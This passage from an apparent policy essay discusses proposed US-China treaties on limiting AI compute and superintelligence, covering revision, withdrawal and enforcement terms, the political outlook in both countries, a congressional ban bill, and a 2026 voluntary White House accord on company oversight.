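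Scher and colleagues see an advantage in requiring both states to agree to any change, because neither can weaken the limits alone. But a state that wants weaker limits may only need to block every cut, because better algorithms make a fixed limit weaker each year. Under a schedule of automatic cuts, the limit would instead keep falling unless both states agreed to stop it. This arrangement would suit a government worried about AI, but one that expected the schedule to be too strict would probably refuse to sign.

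A treaty between only the United States and China would be the easiest to revise, since two governments can change it whenever both want to. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues expect that, if both countries stopped, the next developer would catch up with them in a couple of years. Their draft therefore lets parties use sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes against any state that tries to build superintelligence, including states that never joined. That goes much further than outvoting a party, because a state that never joined has not agreed even to the treaty's procedure for making decisions.

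Leaving would not protect a dissatisfied party much either, because it would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips. Finke recommends four months' notice and a right to leave only in extraordinary circumstances. He bases the four months on the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far, so that parties could stay ahead of an outsider that started building one.

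Neither government seems close to such a treaty. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), former American national security adviser Jake Sullivan said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI policy centre in Washington, said almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance. Before the two governments agreed on their regular dialogue in September, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advised keeping such talks to a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiating limits.

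Some members of Congress want the United States to act first. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and pausing the most powerful systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) gives the bill little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

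Voluntary agreements don't need ratification. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, according to the Associated Press. The signatories could revise it whenever they agreed, but nobody can enforce it in court and it includes no Chinese company. It covers how companies supervise themselves and sets no limit on how much compute they may use. The audits could still help a later treaty by providing experience of checking what happens inside an AI company, which treaty inspectors would need.
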